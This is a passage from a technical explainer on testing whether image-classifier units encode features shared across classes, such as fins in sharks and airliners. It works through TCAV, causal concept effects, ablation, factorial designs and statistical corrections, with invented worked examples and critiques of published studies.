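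No two handwritten digits differ only in their number, so they paired the most similar ones. For each kind of image, they took equal numbers of twos and threes, recorded a network's final-layer activations for each, and chose the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance between partners. This is a standard calculation called *linear assignment*. It can give a different result from pairing the closest images first, as these invented distances show:

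| | First three | Second three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First two | 1 | 2 |
| Second two | 2 | 6 |

Starting with the closest pair gives a total of 1 + 6 = 7. Linear assignment gives 2 + 2 = 4 and avoids the very poor match.

The method assumes that images with similar activations differ only in the concept being studied. Sonthalia and colleagues state this assumption and call their pairs approximate. It fails if the network hardly represents a property that matters. A shark and a finless object could have similar final activations even though one is in much bluer water, and a unit in an earlier layer might respond to that difference. The fins also contribute to the distance between activations, so if there are more photographs than needed, the matching will favour sharks whose fins are barely visible. Both problems require measuring colour and background and comparing them within each pair,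 as with generated edits.

Sonthalia and colleagues subtracted the activations of the two images in each pair and tested whether the differences pointed in a common direction more than those of random pairs did. They tried this with 46 networks, first within one kind of image and then between kinds:

| Change | Above chance within one kind of image | Above chance between kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
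| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| All ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

Networks therefore often represent what people regard as one concept in several unrelated ways. "Fin" could be another example. A researcher could test this by calculating the direction from finless to finned sharks and using it to distinguish finless from finned aircraft. If it does no better than chance, a single concept vector is unlikely to work for both.

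Success would be harder to interpret, because darkness could produce a common direction if photographs of dirty rooms and dirty kitchens both tend to be darker than photographs of clean ones. The comparison with random pairs would not reveal this. The result for dogs and horses is more convincing because the images ranged from photographs to sketches, which usually have little colour or background. Testing a direction learned from photographs on sketches of sharks and aircraft would be similarly demanding.

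## Testing whether the classifier uses the shared feature

Even if the shark and airliner unit responds to fins and not to water, the classifier may make little use of it. To find out, researchers have to measure class scores as well as activations.

### A readable property may have no effect

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, added ten colours to FashionMNIST's small grey pictures of clothing and varied how closely the colour matched the class, from perfectly to not at all. They trained five networks at each level, then trained linear classifiers to predict the colour from the networks' activations. These classifiers could still predict the colour when it was random, and so useless for recognising clothes. This makes sense because a network computes its activations from coloured pixels, and training rewards correct labels but does not reward discarding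 colour.

Walker and colleagues also prove that, in networks whose units output either a positive number or zero, any property the network uses must be linearly readable at some layer, but that the network does not necessarily use every readable property. For example, colour could be readable at one layer, but if a later layer gives it a weight of zero, red and green shirts will produce the same output. The proof guarantees only that a property the network uses is readable at some layer, so failing to read "fin" from one layer does not show that the classifier ignores fins.

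They instead look for concepts in what they call *centroids*. For each activation in a layer, the centroid records how much the sum of the later outputs would change if that activation changed slightly. It therefore describes how the network processes the image after that layer. Colour was readable from the centroids only to the extent that it helped predict the class. This is promising, but the experiment varied how useful colour was in training, which is only indirect evidence of how much each network used it.

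### The TCAV score

Kim and colleagues, who introduced concept vectors, also proposed a way to measure whether a concept matters to a class. It is called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". For each image of the class, the method calculates how much the class score would change if the layer's activations moved slightly along the concept vector:

sensitivity = sum over the layer's units of (change in class score per unit change in activation × the unit's entry in the concept vector)

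TCAV score = images of the class with positive sensitivity ÷ all images of the class

If moving towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. Only the sign of the sensitivity counts, so a tiny effect on every image gives the same score as a large one. Kim and colleagues note that researchers could use a measure that accounts for size.

Correlated concepts can inflate the score because the concept vector may point partly towards the wrong concept. Suppose a layer has one unit for vertical bars and another for green bars, and the classifier computes the score for "vertical" like this:

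score = 5 × vertical unit + 0 × green unit

If the green bars in the example images are vertical as often as the red bars, the vector for "green" should be close to (0, 1). The sensitivity is then 5 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. If most of the green bars are vertical, the vector may tilt to (0.28, 0.96). The sensitivity then becomes 5 × 0.28 = 1.4 for every image, and the TCAV score is 1.0, even though the classifier gives colour no weight.

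Kim and colleagues' significance test does not detect confounded vectors. They train the vector many times, typically 500, against different random images, and check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This catches meaningless vectors, but a confounded vector would pass because the concept's example images stay the same and would tilt it the same way every time.

Choosing better negative examples may help more. Kim and colleagues describe *relative* concept vectors, whose negative examples show related concepts, such as dots and meshes for "striped". For "fin", the negative examples could be finless objects in open water. Blue would then no longer distinguish the two sets, so the vector would be less likely to include it.

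### The causal concept effect

A more direct approach is to change the concept in the image and measure the output. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept as:

causal concept effect = average output with the concept switched on − average output with it switched off

Everything else about the images has to stay the same. The calculation is the one medical researchers use for the average effect of a treatment. It also matches the feature effect for rendered sharks with and without fins, except that it uses the classifier's output instead of a unit's activation.

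Goyal and colleagues compared this measure with TCAV on pictures of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, and the researchers could recolour any bar without changing its position or width.

| Training images | Causal effect of colour | TCAV score for colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both colours equally common in each class | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of horizontal bars red, 90% of vertical bars green | 0 | 1.0 |

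With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour in both cases, and recolouring a bar did not change its prediction. TCAV still gave colour the highest possible score in the second case, which Goyal and colleagues think probably happened because colour was correlated with class. The experiment also shows that a strong correlation in the training images does not always produce a shortcut. Colour predicted the class perfectly in the experiments of Scimeca and colleagues, but here 10% of the images were exceptions, and these were enough to prevent a shortcut. The same may not be true of photographs, which are much more complex than bars.

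A TCAV score of zero can mean either that the concept has no effect on the class score for any image or that it lowers the score for every image.

The causal effect assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, but Goyal and colleagues point out that this fails for concepts that exclude each other. When exact editing is impossible, they use an image generator, which may add a car instead of a bicycle. As with activations, the average can also hide opposite effects, for example if fins raise the shark score in side views and lower it in front views.

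Measured changes have also exposed problems with other methods. *CEBaB* (2022) provides pairs of texts for comparing the actual change in a language model's predictions with the change that an explanation method predicts. Most of the methods tested, which included TCAV, could not beat a simple baseline. This result is for text, so it may not apply to images.

The causal effect of fins does not show which part of the network is responsible, because fins could raise the shark score through units other than the one under study. A full account needs three measurements:

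| Question | What changes | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the unit respond to fins? | Fins in the image | Unit's activation |
| Do fins affect the prediction? | Fins in the image | Class scores |
| Does the unit affect the prediction? | Unit's activation | Class scores |

### How to ablate a shared feature

Ablation answers the last of these questions. For a feature that sharks and airliners appear to share, the procedure is:

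1. Collect images of both classes and of several control classes. Strawberries have neither fins nor blue surroundings. Speedboats and hot-air balloons have blue surroundings but no fins.
2. Record the score of the correct class for each image.
3. Remove the feature from the layer's activations and let the rest of the network compute new scores.
4. Calculate the average drop for each class.
5. Repeat with random directions of equal size, and compare the drops.

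If the classifier uses the feature for both sharks and airliners, both scores should fall clearly more than they do for random directions. A similar fall for speedboats and balloons would suggest that the feature represents blue surroundings. If their scores don't fall, the feature could still represent blue surroundings, because the classifier may recognise speedboats by their hulls and ignore the water.

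To remove a single unit, a researcher sets its activation to zero or to its average. For a concept vector of length 1, the rule is:

new activations = old activations − (activation of the vector × the vector)

Suppose two units have activations of 5 and 0, and the concept vector is (0.8, 0.6). The vector's activation is 5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 4. Subtracting 4 × (0.8, 0.6) from the units' activations leaves 1.8 and −2.4, which brings the vector's activation to zero. But these units never produce negative numbers, so the later layers receive an input unlike any they had in training. Some of the drop in score may come from this unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the concept.

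The random directions show how much damage a change of this size does by itself, so they have to be scaled to match. In a layer of 768 units, the activation along a random direction is typically only about 4% of the length of the full activation vector, so removing it changes almost nothing. A fair comparison for the example above subtracts a random vector of length 4.

To remove one of a sparse autoencoder's directions, a researcher sets its coefficient to zero and rebuilds the activations from the remaining directions. Rebuilding introduces small errors even when no direction is removed, so the test also needs a baseline that uses activations rebuilt from all the directions.

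### A tower in churches and petrol pumps

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, applied a similar method to a direction that two classes share. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer before the class scores of a ResNet-18, which sorted photographs into ten ImageNet classes. One direction was often active both for churches and for petrol pumps with a tower-like shape. To suppress it, he weakened the weights that connect the layer to the class scores:

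new weight = old weight × (1 − strength × size of the unit's entry in the direction)

If the value in brackets is negative, the method replaces it with zero. For example, with a strength of 2 and an entry of 0.3, the weight falls to 40% of its old value.

Suppressing the tower direction lowered accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly changed it for churches, and strengthening it raised accuracy for petrol pumps. Flovik concludes that the network needs the tower shape to recognise certain older, column-shaped pumps, while churches have other recognisable features, such as stained glass. The two classes can therefore share a feature that the network needs for only one of them. However, accuracy changes only when another class scores higher than the correct one. The church score may also have fallen, but not by enough to change the answer, which is why the procedure above measures scores.

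Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly when Flovik suppressed the direction and fell when he strengthened it. He interprets this as a sign that the network had learned to treat towers as evidence against a chain saw. But the edit may have affected more than towers, because it weakens the connections of every unit with an entry in the direction, even for images without a tower, and those units may also carry other features. Random edits of the same strength would help distinguish these explanations.

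Flovik also calculates how strongly he must suppress a direction to bring a class's score, excluding its constant term, to zero. Comparing this strength for sharks and airliners would show which class depends more on the shared direction.

### Removing directions for aircraft parts

Suppressing a direction can also have almost no effect. Sharma chose eight directions from the sparse autoencoder trained on an aircraft classifier, including those for landing gear, windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each direction, he took the 50 image patches that activated it most. He blurred either the patch or its surroundings in the photograph. In a separate test, he removed the direction from the activations. The table gives the average drop in the correct class's score and the share of predictions that changed, with each result followed by its random control.

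| Change | Drop in score | Random control | Predictions changed | Random control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur 3 by 3 patches | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22% | 4.5% |
| Remove direction at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Remove direction at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

Sharma concludes that the directions identify important regions of the image, but that the classifier uses evidence spread over many directions and positions. This seems right, though blurring a region is not equivalent to removing a direction. A block of 3 by 3 patches covers 18% of the image, and blurring it destroys everything there, including anything unrelated to the direction.

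The random control for removal is also weak. Only a few of the dictionary's 8,192 directions are meant to be active at any position, so a randomly chosen one is probably inactive, and removing it would change nothing. The 0.098 therefore shows only that removing an active direction does more than removing an inactive one, not that the chosen direction matters more than other active directions of the same size.

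The direction most widely shared between aircraft types responded mainly to the fairings under the wings that cover the flap mechanism. Removing it everywhere lowered the score by only 0.012, the smallest drop of the eight, but blurring the area around the fairings changed 54% of predictions. If the shark and airliner direction behaved like this, the classifier might still use fins, because several directions may represent them and removing one would leave the others in place. Sharma suggests removing groups of related directions together.

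### Keeping only bird concepts or only background concepts

In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) removed whole groups of concepts from a classifier trained on Waterbirds images that showed each kind of bird on its usual background. CLIP scored each image for named concepts, and the classifier combined about ten of these scores for each class, not necessarily linearly.

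The researchers sorted the concepts by hand. "Duck-like body" and "hooked seabird beak" counted as bird concepts, and "lake", "harbor" and "tree" as background concepts. They then kept only one group. In the "removed" condition, they set the other group's contributions to zero. In the "retrained" condition, they also retrained the classifier on the remaining concepts. The table shows accuracy for each combination of bird and background.

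| Concepts kept | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 58.0% | 34.9% | 99.6% | 89.3% |
| Bird only, rest removed | 97.7% | 11.7% | 100% | 36.1% |
| Bird only, retrained | 68.1% | 41.3% | 98.9% | 82.7% |
| Background only, rest removed | 45.5% | 22.1% | 99.1% | 89.9% |
| Background only, retrained | 47.6% | 23.2% | 99.1% | 90.0% |

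Accuracy was lowest on waterbirds on land throughout. Retraining the classifier with only bird concepts raised accuracy on this group from 34.9% to 41.3%, while retraining it with only background concepts lowered it to 23.2%. Bénard and colleagues conclude that the original classifier relied on the background, and that bird concepts are enough for robust classification.

The second conclusion is too strong. Even with only bird concepts, the retrained classifier recognised 83% of waterbirds on water but only 41% of those on land. The background is the main difference between these groups, so the scores for bird concepts must still depend on it. CLIP scores the whole image, so water around a bird could raise the score for "duck-like body". The sorting of concepts was also debatable, since the background group included "lacelike", "matted" and "porous", which could describe feathers.

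### Why removal without retraining can mislead

Removing the background concepts without retraining made the classifier label nearly every bird a landbird. Accuracy on landbirds on water therefore rose from 58.0% to 97.7%, while accuracy on waterbirds collapsed on both backgrounds.

A simple invented classifier shows how this can happen. It answers "waterbird" if this score is above zero:

2 × seabird beak + 4 × lake − 3

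Each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and half the images show a lake.

| Image | Original score | Lake set to 0 | Lake set to its average, 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird on water | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Landbird on land | −3 | −3 | −1 |

The original classifier relies on the background and gets both unusual combinations wrong. When "lake" is set to zero, no score can exceed zero, so the classifier labels every bird a landbird. It still detects beaks, but the constant of −3 was suited to images in which lakes often added 4 to the score. Setting "lake" to its average instead keeps the scores in balance with the constant, and the classifier gets all four combinations right. Real classifiers are unlikely to recover so completely, but the comparison is easy to make.

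For a simpler, linear classifier, Bénard and colleagues report that removing the background concepts gave 100% accuracy on both usual combinations and 0% on both unusual ones. They call the result a trivial predictor. But a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right about one kind of bird on both backgrounds, so these figures may be wrong.

Another of their tests shows that a removed concept may not match its name. They trained classifiers on photographs in which beds mostly appeared with cats, then tested them on photographs of beds with dogs. The linear classifier recognised 78% of these beds, but none after they removed the concept "cat". Bénard and colleagues conclude that it had relied fully on the cat shortcut. Yet the test photographs showed dogs, so the "cat" score probably reflected dogs or something else in pictures of beds. After the same removal, their non-linear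 classifier still recognised 82% of the beds, down from 87%.

### Removing concepts and then retraining

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) identify two ways removing concepts can fail. The remaining concepts may still carry information about the removed ones, or the classifier may have relied on the removed concepts too heavily to work well without them. They asked six people to pick out the background concepts in two kinds of classifier trained on Waterbirds. PIP-Net uses typical image patches as its concepts, while Post-hoc CBM uses named concepts scored by CLIP. The table gives average accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background.

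| Treatment | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Removal helped PIP-Net slightly and harmed Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because PIP-Net had 100 to 200 concepts to fall back on and Post-hoc CBM only 10 to 30. When a language model chose the concepts to remove from Post-hoc CBM, removal alone left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 64.6% compared with 63.5%, but accuracy on the worst combination fell from 25.8% to 2.5%.

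Ordinary retraining can bring the shortcut back. The training images still pair waterbirds with water, and the retrained classifier replaced removed concepts such as "beach" and "forest" with "water" and "bamboo". CBDebug, their own method, changes the training images as well. It shuffles the labels to break their connection with the removed concepts, and estimates the probability *p* that a given pairing of label and concept scores comes from the shuffled data. Each image then gets a weight:

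weight = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

A waterbird on land is rare in the real data but common after shuffling. An image of one with a *p* of 0.9 gets a weight of 9, while an image of a waterbird on water with a *p* of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.67. CBDebug also blends pictures of the removed concepts into images with low weights. The gain for Post-hoc CBM was large, but its standard deviation between sessions was 16 points.

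To test whether the original classifier uses the fin direction, researchers need to ablate that direction without retraining, compare the effect with that of ablating random directions, and report results separately for each combination of object and background. If the classifier is retrained and still recognises sharks without the fin direction, then sharks can be recognised in some other way, but the original classifier may still have used fins.

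### When there is no shortcut to remove

These tests need a classifier that has learned the shortcut in the first place. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, planned to use Waterbirds to check whether sparse autoencoders separate birds from backgrounds. They would train a linear classifier on the biased images, remove the directions that contributed most to the background correlation, retrain the classifier on what was left, and calculate:

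share recovered = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) ÷ (accuracy when trained on unbiased images − original accuracy)

But the three networks they used, DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, did not seem to pick up the correlation. If accuracy is 94% with biased training and 95% with unbiased training, the denominator is only one point, so a random change of half a point in the numerator looks like a 50% recovery. They found the measure too noisy to be informative and dropped it.

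Dhimoila and colleagues mention this in passing and do not explain it. It appears to conflict with the strong background effects in the concept bottleneck models, but those models had to classify birds from a few concept scores, whereas a linear classifier on a network's full activations has much more information about the bird. A researcher should therefore confirm that changing the background changes the class scores before trying to remove a background shortcut. If it does not, a small effect from ablation is expected and does not show whether the ablation removed the right direction.

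## Combining the tests into a verdict, with a worked example

In a *factorial design*, the researcher measures every combination of background swap and object removal in one experiment. Both effects are then on the same scale, and the researcher can see whether one depends on the other.

### Four kinds of image, two effects

All the activations in this example are invented. A researcher pastes the objects from 50 photographs of sharks and 50 of airliners onto ten backgrounds per class, five of them blue (open water for sharks, sky for airliners) and five of other kinds. Even the blue backgrounds are new photographs, so every composite has similar flaws. The researcher also measures the unit's activation for each background without an object. The averages are:

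| | Object, blue background | Object, other background | Blue background alone | Other background alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharks | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Airliners | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

As formulas, the object and background effects are:

object effect = [(object on blue − blue alone) + (object on other − other alone)] ÷ 2

background effect = [(object on blue − object on other) + (blue alone − other alone)] ÷ 2

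For sharks, these give:

object effect = [(0.80 − 0.40) + (0.50 − 0.10)] ÷ 2 = 0.40

background effect = [(0.80 − 0.50) + (0.40 − 0.10)] ÷ 2 = 0.30

For airliners, the same formulas give an object effect of 0.10 and a background effect of 0.55. An *interaction* is the extent to which the object's effect depends on the background:

interaction = (object on blue − blue alone) − (object on other − other alone)

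This is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0 for sharks and 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 for airliners, so the effects are additive. A shark on blue scores 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.80, and an airliner on blue scores 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.55 = 0.70.

The unit therefore responds about equally to typical pictures of the two classes, but for different reasons. The shark accounts for more than half of the rise from 0.10 to 0.80, while the airliner accounts for less than a sixth of the rise from 0.05 to 0.70. Even that small effect may have little to do with airliners, because any solid object in the middle of a picture might raise the activation slightly. Pasting in boulders of the same size would give a baseline. If a boulder adds 0.08, the airliner's own features add almost nothing.

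### Separating the sky from its colour

The airliners' background effect of 0.55 could come from the sky as a scene or from its blue colour. To find out, the researcher adds a blue-tinted scene without sky and a grey sky, again without airliners:

| | Blue | Not blue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sky | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| No sky | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The formulas work the same way with colour and scene in place of object and background:

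colour effect = [(0.60 − 0.12) + (0.50 − 0.05)] ÷ 2 = 0.465

scene effect = [(0.60 − 0.50) + (0.12 − 0.05)] ÷ 2 = 0.085

Together they make up the whole 0.55, and colour accounts for about 85% of it. The interaction of 0.03 is too small to change this conclusion.

### The verdict

These results do not support the claim that the unit detects a feature that sharks and airliners share. It responds mainly to blue in the airliner images, and to both the animal and the background in the shark images. The researcher would have to repeat the colour test with water to find out whether blue also causes the response to the shark's background. The response to the shark itself may come from its fins, but it could also come from its grey skin or its pose.

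The verdict would change if both object effects were large. Suppose the four activations for airliners were 0.70, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05. The object effect would be 0.40, the same as for sharks, and the background effect would be 0.25. A shared feature would be plausible, even though blue also raised the activation. The next step would be to remove the fins from both objects. If activation fell by a similar amount in both classes, fins would be the likely shared feature. If removing fins lowered activation only for sharks, and removing engines lowered it only for airliners, the unit would be polysemantic.

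| Object effects | Background effects | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large in both classes | Small in both | Shared feature plausible |
| Large in both classes | Large in one or both | Shared feature plausible, with a confound |
| Large in one class only | Large in the other | No evidence of a shared feature |
| Small in both classes | Large in both | Possibly a shared confound |

None of these verdicts shows whether the classifier uses the unit, which requires ablation.

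### When the object matters only against its usual background

Averages can mislead when there is an interaction. In this second invented example, the shark matters only in blue water:

| | Blue background | Other background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shark present | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Shark absent | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference made by the shark | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The shark adds 0.60 in blue water and nothing elsewhere, so the interaction is 0.60. The object effect is the average of these two differences, 0.30. That is not far below the 0.40 in the first example, but it doesn't match the shark's effect on either kind of background. When the interaction is large, researchers should report the object's effect on each kind of background separately.

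The interaction is positive if a unit needs both fins and water to respond, and negative if it responds fully to either one, because the second cue then adds little.

Some interactions arise only because units output zero instead of negative numbers. Suppose a unit adds 0.5 for fins and 0.4 for blue, then subtracts 0.5. With both present, it outputs 0.4. With only one or neither, the sum is zero or less, so it outputs zero. The interaction is 0.4, although the unit only adds its inputs and replaces negative sums with zero. Measuring the sum before that replacement would show no interaction.

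Interactions seem to be common in real networks. Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, showed networks a square of one colour on a background of another, in many combinations. They then divided the variation in a layer's activations into shares:

total variance = variance due to object colour + variance due to background colour + remainder

A network always gives the same output for the same image, so the remainder here is all interaction. In the last layer before the class scores of AlexNet, the square's colour accounted for 19.2% of the variance, the background's colour for 39.9% and the interaction for 40.8%. A more realistic test used 3D models of objects such as cars and chairs, and varied the choice of model and the colour of either the object or the background. In that test, the remainder was about 20 to 25% in the same layer of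 three networks. An interaction of exactly zero, as in the shark and airliner example, would be unusual.

The realistic test also reversed which colour had the larger effect on AlexNet, with 24.0% of the variance due to the object's colour and 14.4% due to the background's. Results from simple shapes may therefore not carry over to photographs.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, most backgrounds reduced classifiers' accuracy more when the pasted object was less like the object originally photographed there. A smaller group, more often human settings than natural ones, had the opposite effect. An average over ten backgrounds could hide such differences, so it is worth checking whether one or two backgrounds produce most of the effect.

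### How many independent cases there are

Fifty sharks on ten backgrounds make 500 composites but only 50 independent cases. The ten composites of one shark all have the same fins, pose and lighting, so a shark that happens to excite the unit strongly will probably do so ten times. To estimate the uncertainty, a researcher should resample the source photographs, not the composites:

1. Calculate the object effect separately for each photograph, using all its backgrounds.
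2. Draw 50 photographs at random, allowing repeats, and average their effects.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the averages is the 95% confidence interval.

Suppose the sharks' individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of their average is 0.20 ÷ √50 = 0.028, which gives an interval of about 0.34 to 0.46. Treating the 500 composites as independent would give a standard error of 0.20 ÷ √500 = 0.009 and an interval of 0.38 to 0.42, which is much too narrow if composites of the same shark hardly differ.

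This procedure does not account for the choice of backgrounds. If one of the hillsides contains a blue lake, the lake will affect the composites of all 50 sharks. *How Far Is Too Far?* uses only 260 backgrounds for its 953,862 composites, but its standard errors account for many composites sharing a background or a cut-out object. Ten backgrounds are few for a conclusion about backgrounds in general, so using 50 sharks on 50 backgrounds would be better than adding more composites with the same ten.

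A claim about a kind of network, rather than one particular network, needs evidence from several trained networks, because testing one network on more photographs cannot show that a second would learn the same unit. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, trained 20 copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights and treated each network, rather than each unit or image, as an independent case.

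### Testing many concepts

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. If someone tests 1,000 concepts and none has a real effect, about 50 will appear significant. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) gives a similar calculation for possible connections among 80 neurons, where 6,320 tests would produce about 316 false discoveries.

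The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 concepts, it falls from 0.05 to 0.00005. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) explains that this limits the probability of even one false positive, whereas the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the average share of false positives among the accepted results. The second procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own threshold:

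threshold for the *i*-th smallest p-value = *i* × 0.05 ÷ number of tests

The researcher finds the last p-value that does not exceed its threshold and accepts that result and all those before it. With 1,000 tests, the threshold for the 20th smallest p-value is 0.001. Units in the same layer often respond to the same things, so their tests are not independent. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works under any form of dependence and, for 1,000 tests, divides each threshold by a further 7.5.

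The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is reasonable for a first search, where later tests can eliminate false positives. The Bonferroni correction is safer for a claim about a particular unit. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses the Bonferroni correction to test which neurons are associated with which concepts in a network for tabular data.

The number of tests has to include every unit and concept the researcher searched, even those left out of the publication. Searching also makes the best-scoring unit look better than it is. According to *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the possible gap between a unit's measured and true match with a concept depends partly on the number of candidate concepts. A simple precaution is to choose the unit with one set of photographs and measure its effects with another.

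Some misleading results survive any correction for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Without a correction for multiple tests, the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper reports similar results for a language network with random weights, whose activations appeared to represent whether film reviews were positive. Such a correction would remove the weak correlations, but other effects can be much larger than chance and still be no larger than those in a random network.

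The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights. If the trained network gives a stronger result than each of 20 random ones, the p-value is 1 ÷ 21, or just under 0.05. That is low enough for a single test, but reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 concepts would take about 20,000 random networks. Comparing the result with the highest score that any concept reaches in each random network needs fewer random networks, because the highest score already accounts for testing many concepts.

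### Showing that a confound is negligible

A small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real background effect, so a non-significant result is not enough to conclude that a unit ignores the background. To show that a confound is negligible, researchers have to decide in advance on the smallest effect that matters, and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it.

Suppose the researcher settles on 0.15 for the shark and airliner unit, because pasting in boulders and other unrelated objects can change its activation by almost that much. Here are some possible results for a background effect:

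| Background effect | 95% confidence interval | Significant? | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.08 | −0.04 to 0.20 | No | Undecided |
| 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | Yes | Negligible |
| 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.36 | Yes | Large enough to matter |

In the top row, the true effect could be as high as 0.20, so the experiment needs more photographs. In the middle row, the effect is probably real but too small to matter. The same rule applies to the airliners' object effect of 0.10. An interval of 0.06 to 0.14 would show that it is too small to matter, but an interval of 0.02 to 0.18 would not.

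Choosing the limit before seeing the results is important because a researcher could otherwise choose 0.05 to make the airliner result matter or 0.35 to dismiss the sharks' background effect.

### A precedent: units that seem to recognise numbers

Research on whether networks have a sense of number shows how a test can go wrong without such a limit. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, showed an ImageNet classifier pictures of 1 to 30 dots. More dots usually cover a larger area, so area is a confound for number in the same way that blue is for fins. To control for this, they used three sets of pictures:

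- dots of random size and spacing;
- dots whose total area and density were the same for every number;
- items of different shapes that together filled an outline of constant size.

There were 336 pictures, seven for each combination of 16 numbers and three picture sets. They analysed each unit with a *two-way analysis of variance*, a standard test for factorial designs. A unit counted as number-selective if number had a significant effect (p < 0.01) but neither the picture set nor the interaction between the two did. Of 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met this criterion.

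If the test's assumptions hold, a threshold of 1% should produce at most about 376 false positives among that many units, so multiple testing alone does not explain the result. However, Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis with more pictures, and the share of number-selective units fell to about 2% with 20 pictures per combination and to zero with 80. When they used the original pictures on a network with random weights, 12.8% of the units passed, more than in the trained network. They concluded that the number-selective units were a product of the small sample.

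Zhang and Wu are right that the criterion is unreliable, but the drop to zero does not show that no unit responds to number. Adding pictures makes it easier to detect both a real effect of number and slight effects of the picture set. Units that respond mostly to number and very slightly to area would pass with seven pictures and fail with 80. This probably explains much of the decline.

Another of their experiments supports this interpretation. They trained a network to count and tested it on pictures in which the objects varied more in size. With 100 pictures per combination, no units met the criterion, but the network chose the right number out of 16 options 64.2% of the time.

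Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, found a similar mismatch using 16,000 pictures of everyday objects. Only 0.39% of units passed in a network trained to recognise objects, which judged number poorly, and even fewer (0.05%) passed in a network trained on number, which judged it much better. Brandes et al. suggest that such networks represent number across many units.

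Researchers disagree about how to interpret number-selective units in untrained networks. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* treats them as evidence that a sense of number arises from the structure of the visual system. That may be right, but random units that respond to some mixture of dot size and spacing could also pass a weak test for number selectivity.

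The criterion is still in use. Cho and colleagues applied it without correcting for multiple tests, and 7.7% of units passed in untrained networks, compared with 5.7% in trained ones. But trained networks did better on a harder task, in which a linear classifier used a network's activations to decide which of two pictures had the higher proportion of white dots when the other had more white dots in total. The classifier was right 60.6% of the time for trained networks and 49.9% of the time, which is chance level, for untrained ones.

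For the shark and airliner unit, a criterion of this kind would require a significant object effect in both classes and no significant background effect. A study with few photographs could miss the background effect and lead us to count fins as a shared feature. A better criterion would require the object effects to be clearly above the smallest effect that matters and the background effects to be clearly below it.

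### Checklist for a published claim of sharing

- **Combinations:** The study gives all four average activations for each class, from images with similar flaws.
- **Object:** The object effect is large enough to matter in every class that supposedly shares the feature, and larger than the effect of unrelated objects.
- **Feature:** Removing the same part, such as the fins, lowers the activation in each class.
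- **Confounds:** The study tests scene and colour separately, and the confidence intervals rule out effects large enough to matter.
- **Interactions:** If the object's effect depends on the background, the study reports it for each kind of background.
- **Sample:** The confidence intervals treat source photographs as the independent cases and allow for the choice of backgrounds.
- **Search:** The study states how many units and concepts the researchers examined, corrects for that number and confirms the result on new photographs.
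- **Random networks:** The same analysis gives a clearly weaker result on networks with random weights.
- **Use:** If the study claims that the classifier relies on the feature, it includes an ablation.

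## Confounds and ambiguities that the controls leave

A study can meet every item on this checklist and still be wrong about what a unit responds to. Its controls cover only the confounds that researchers thought of, such as scene and colour, but photographs also differ in ways that people cannot see.

### Traces of cameras and image files

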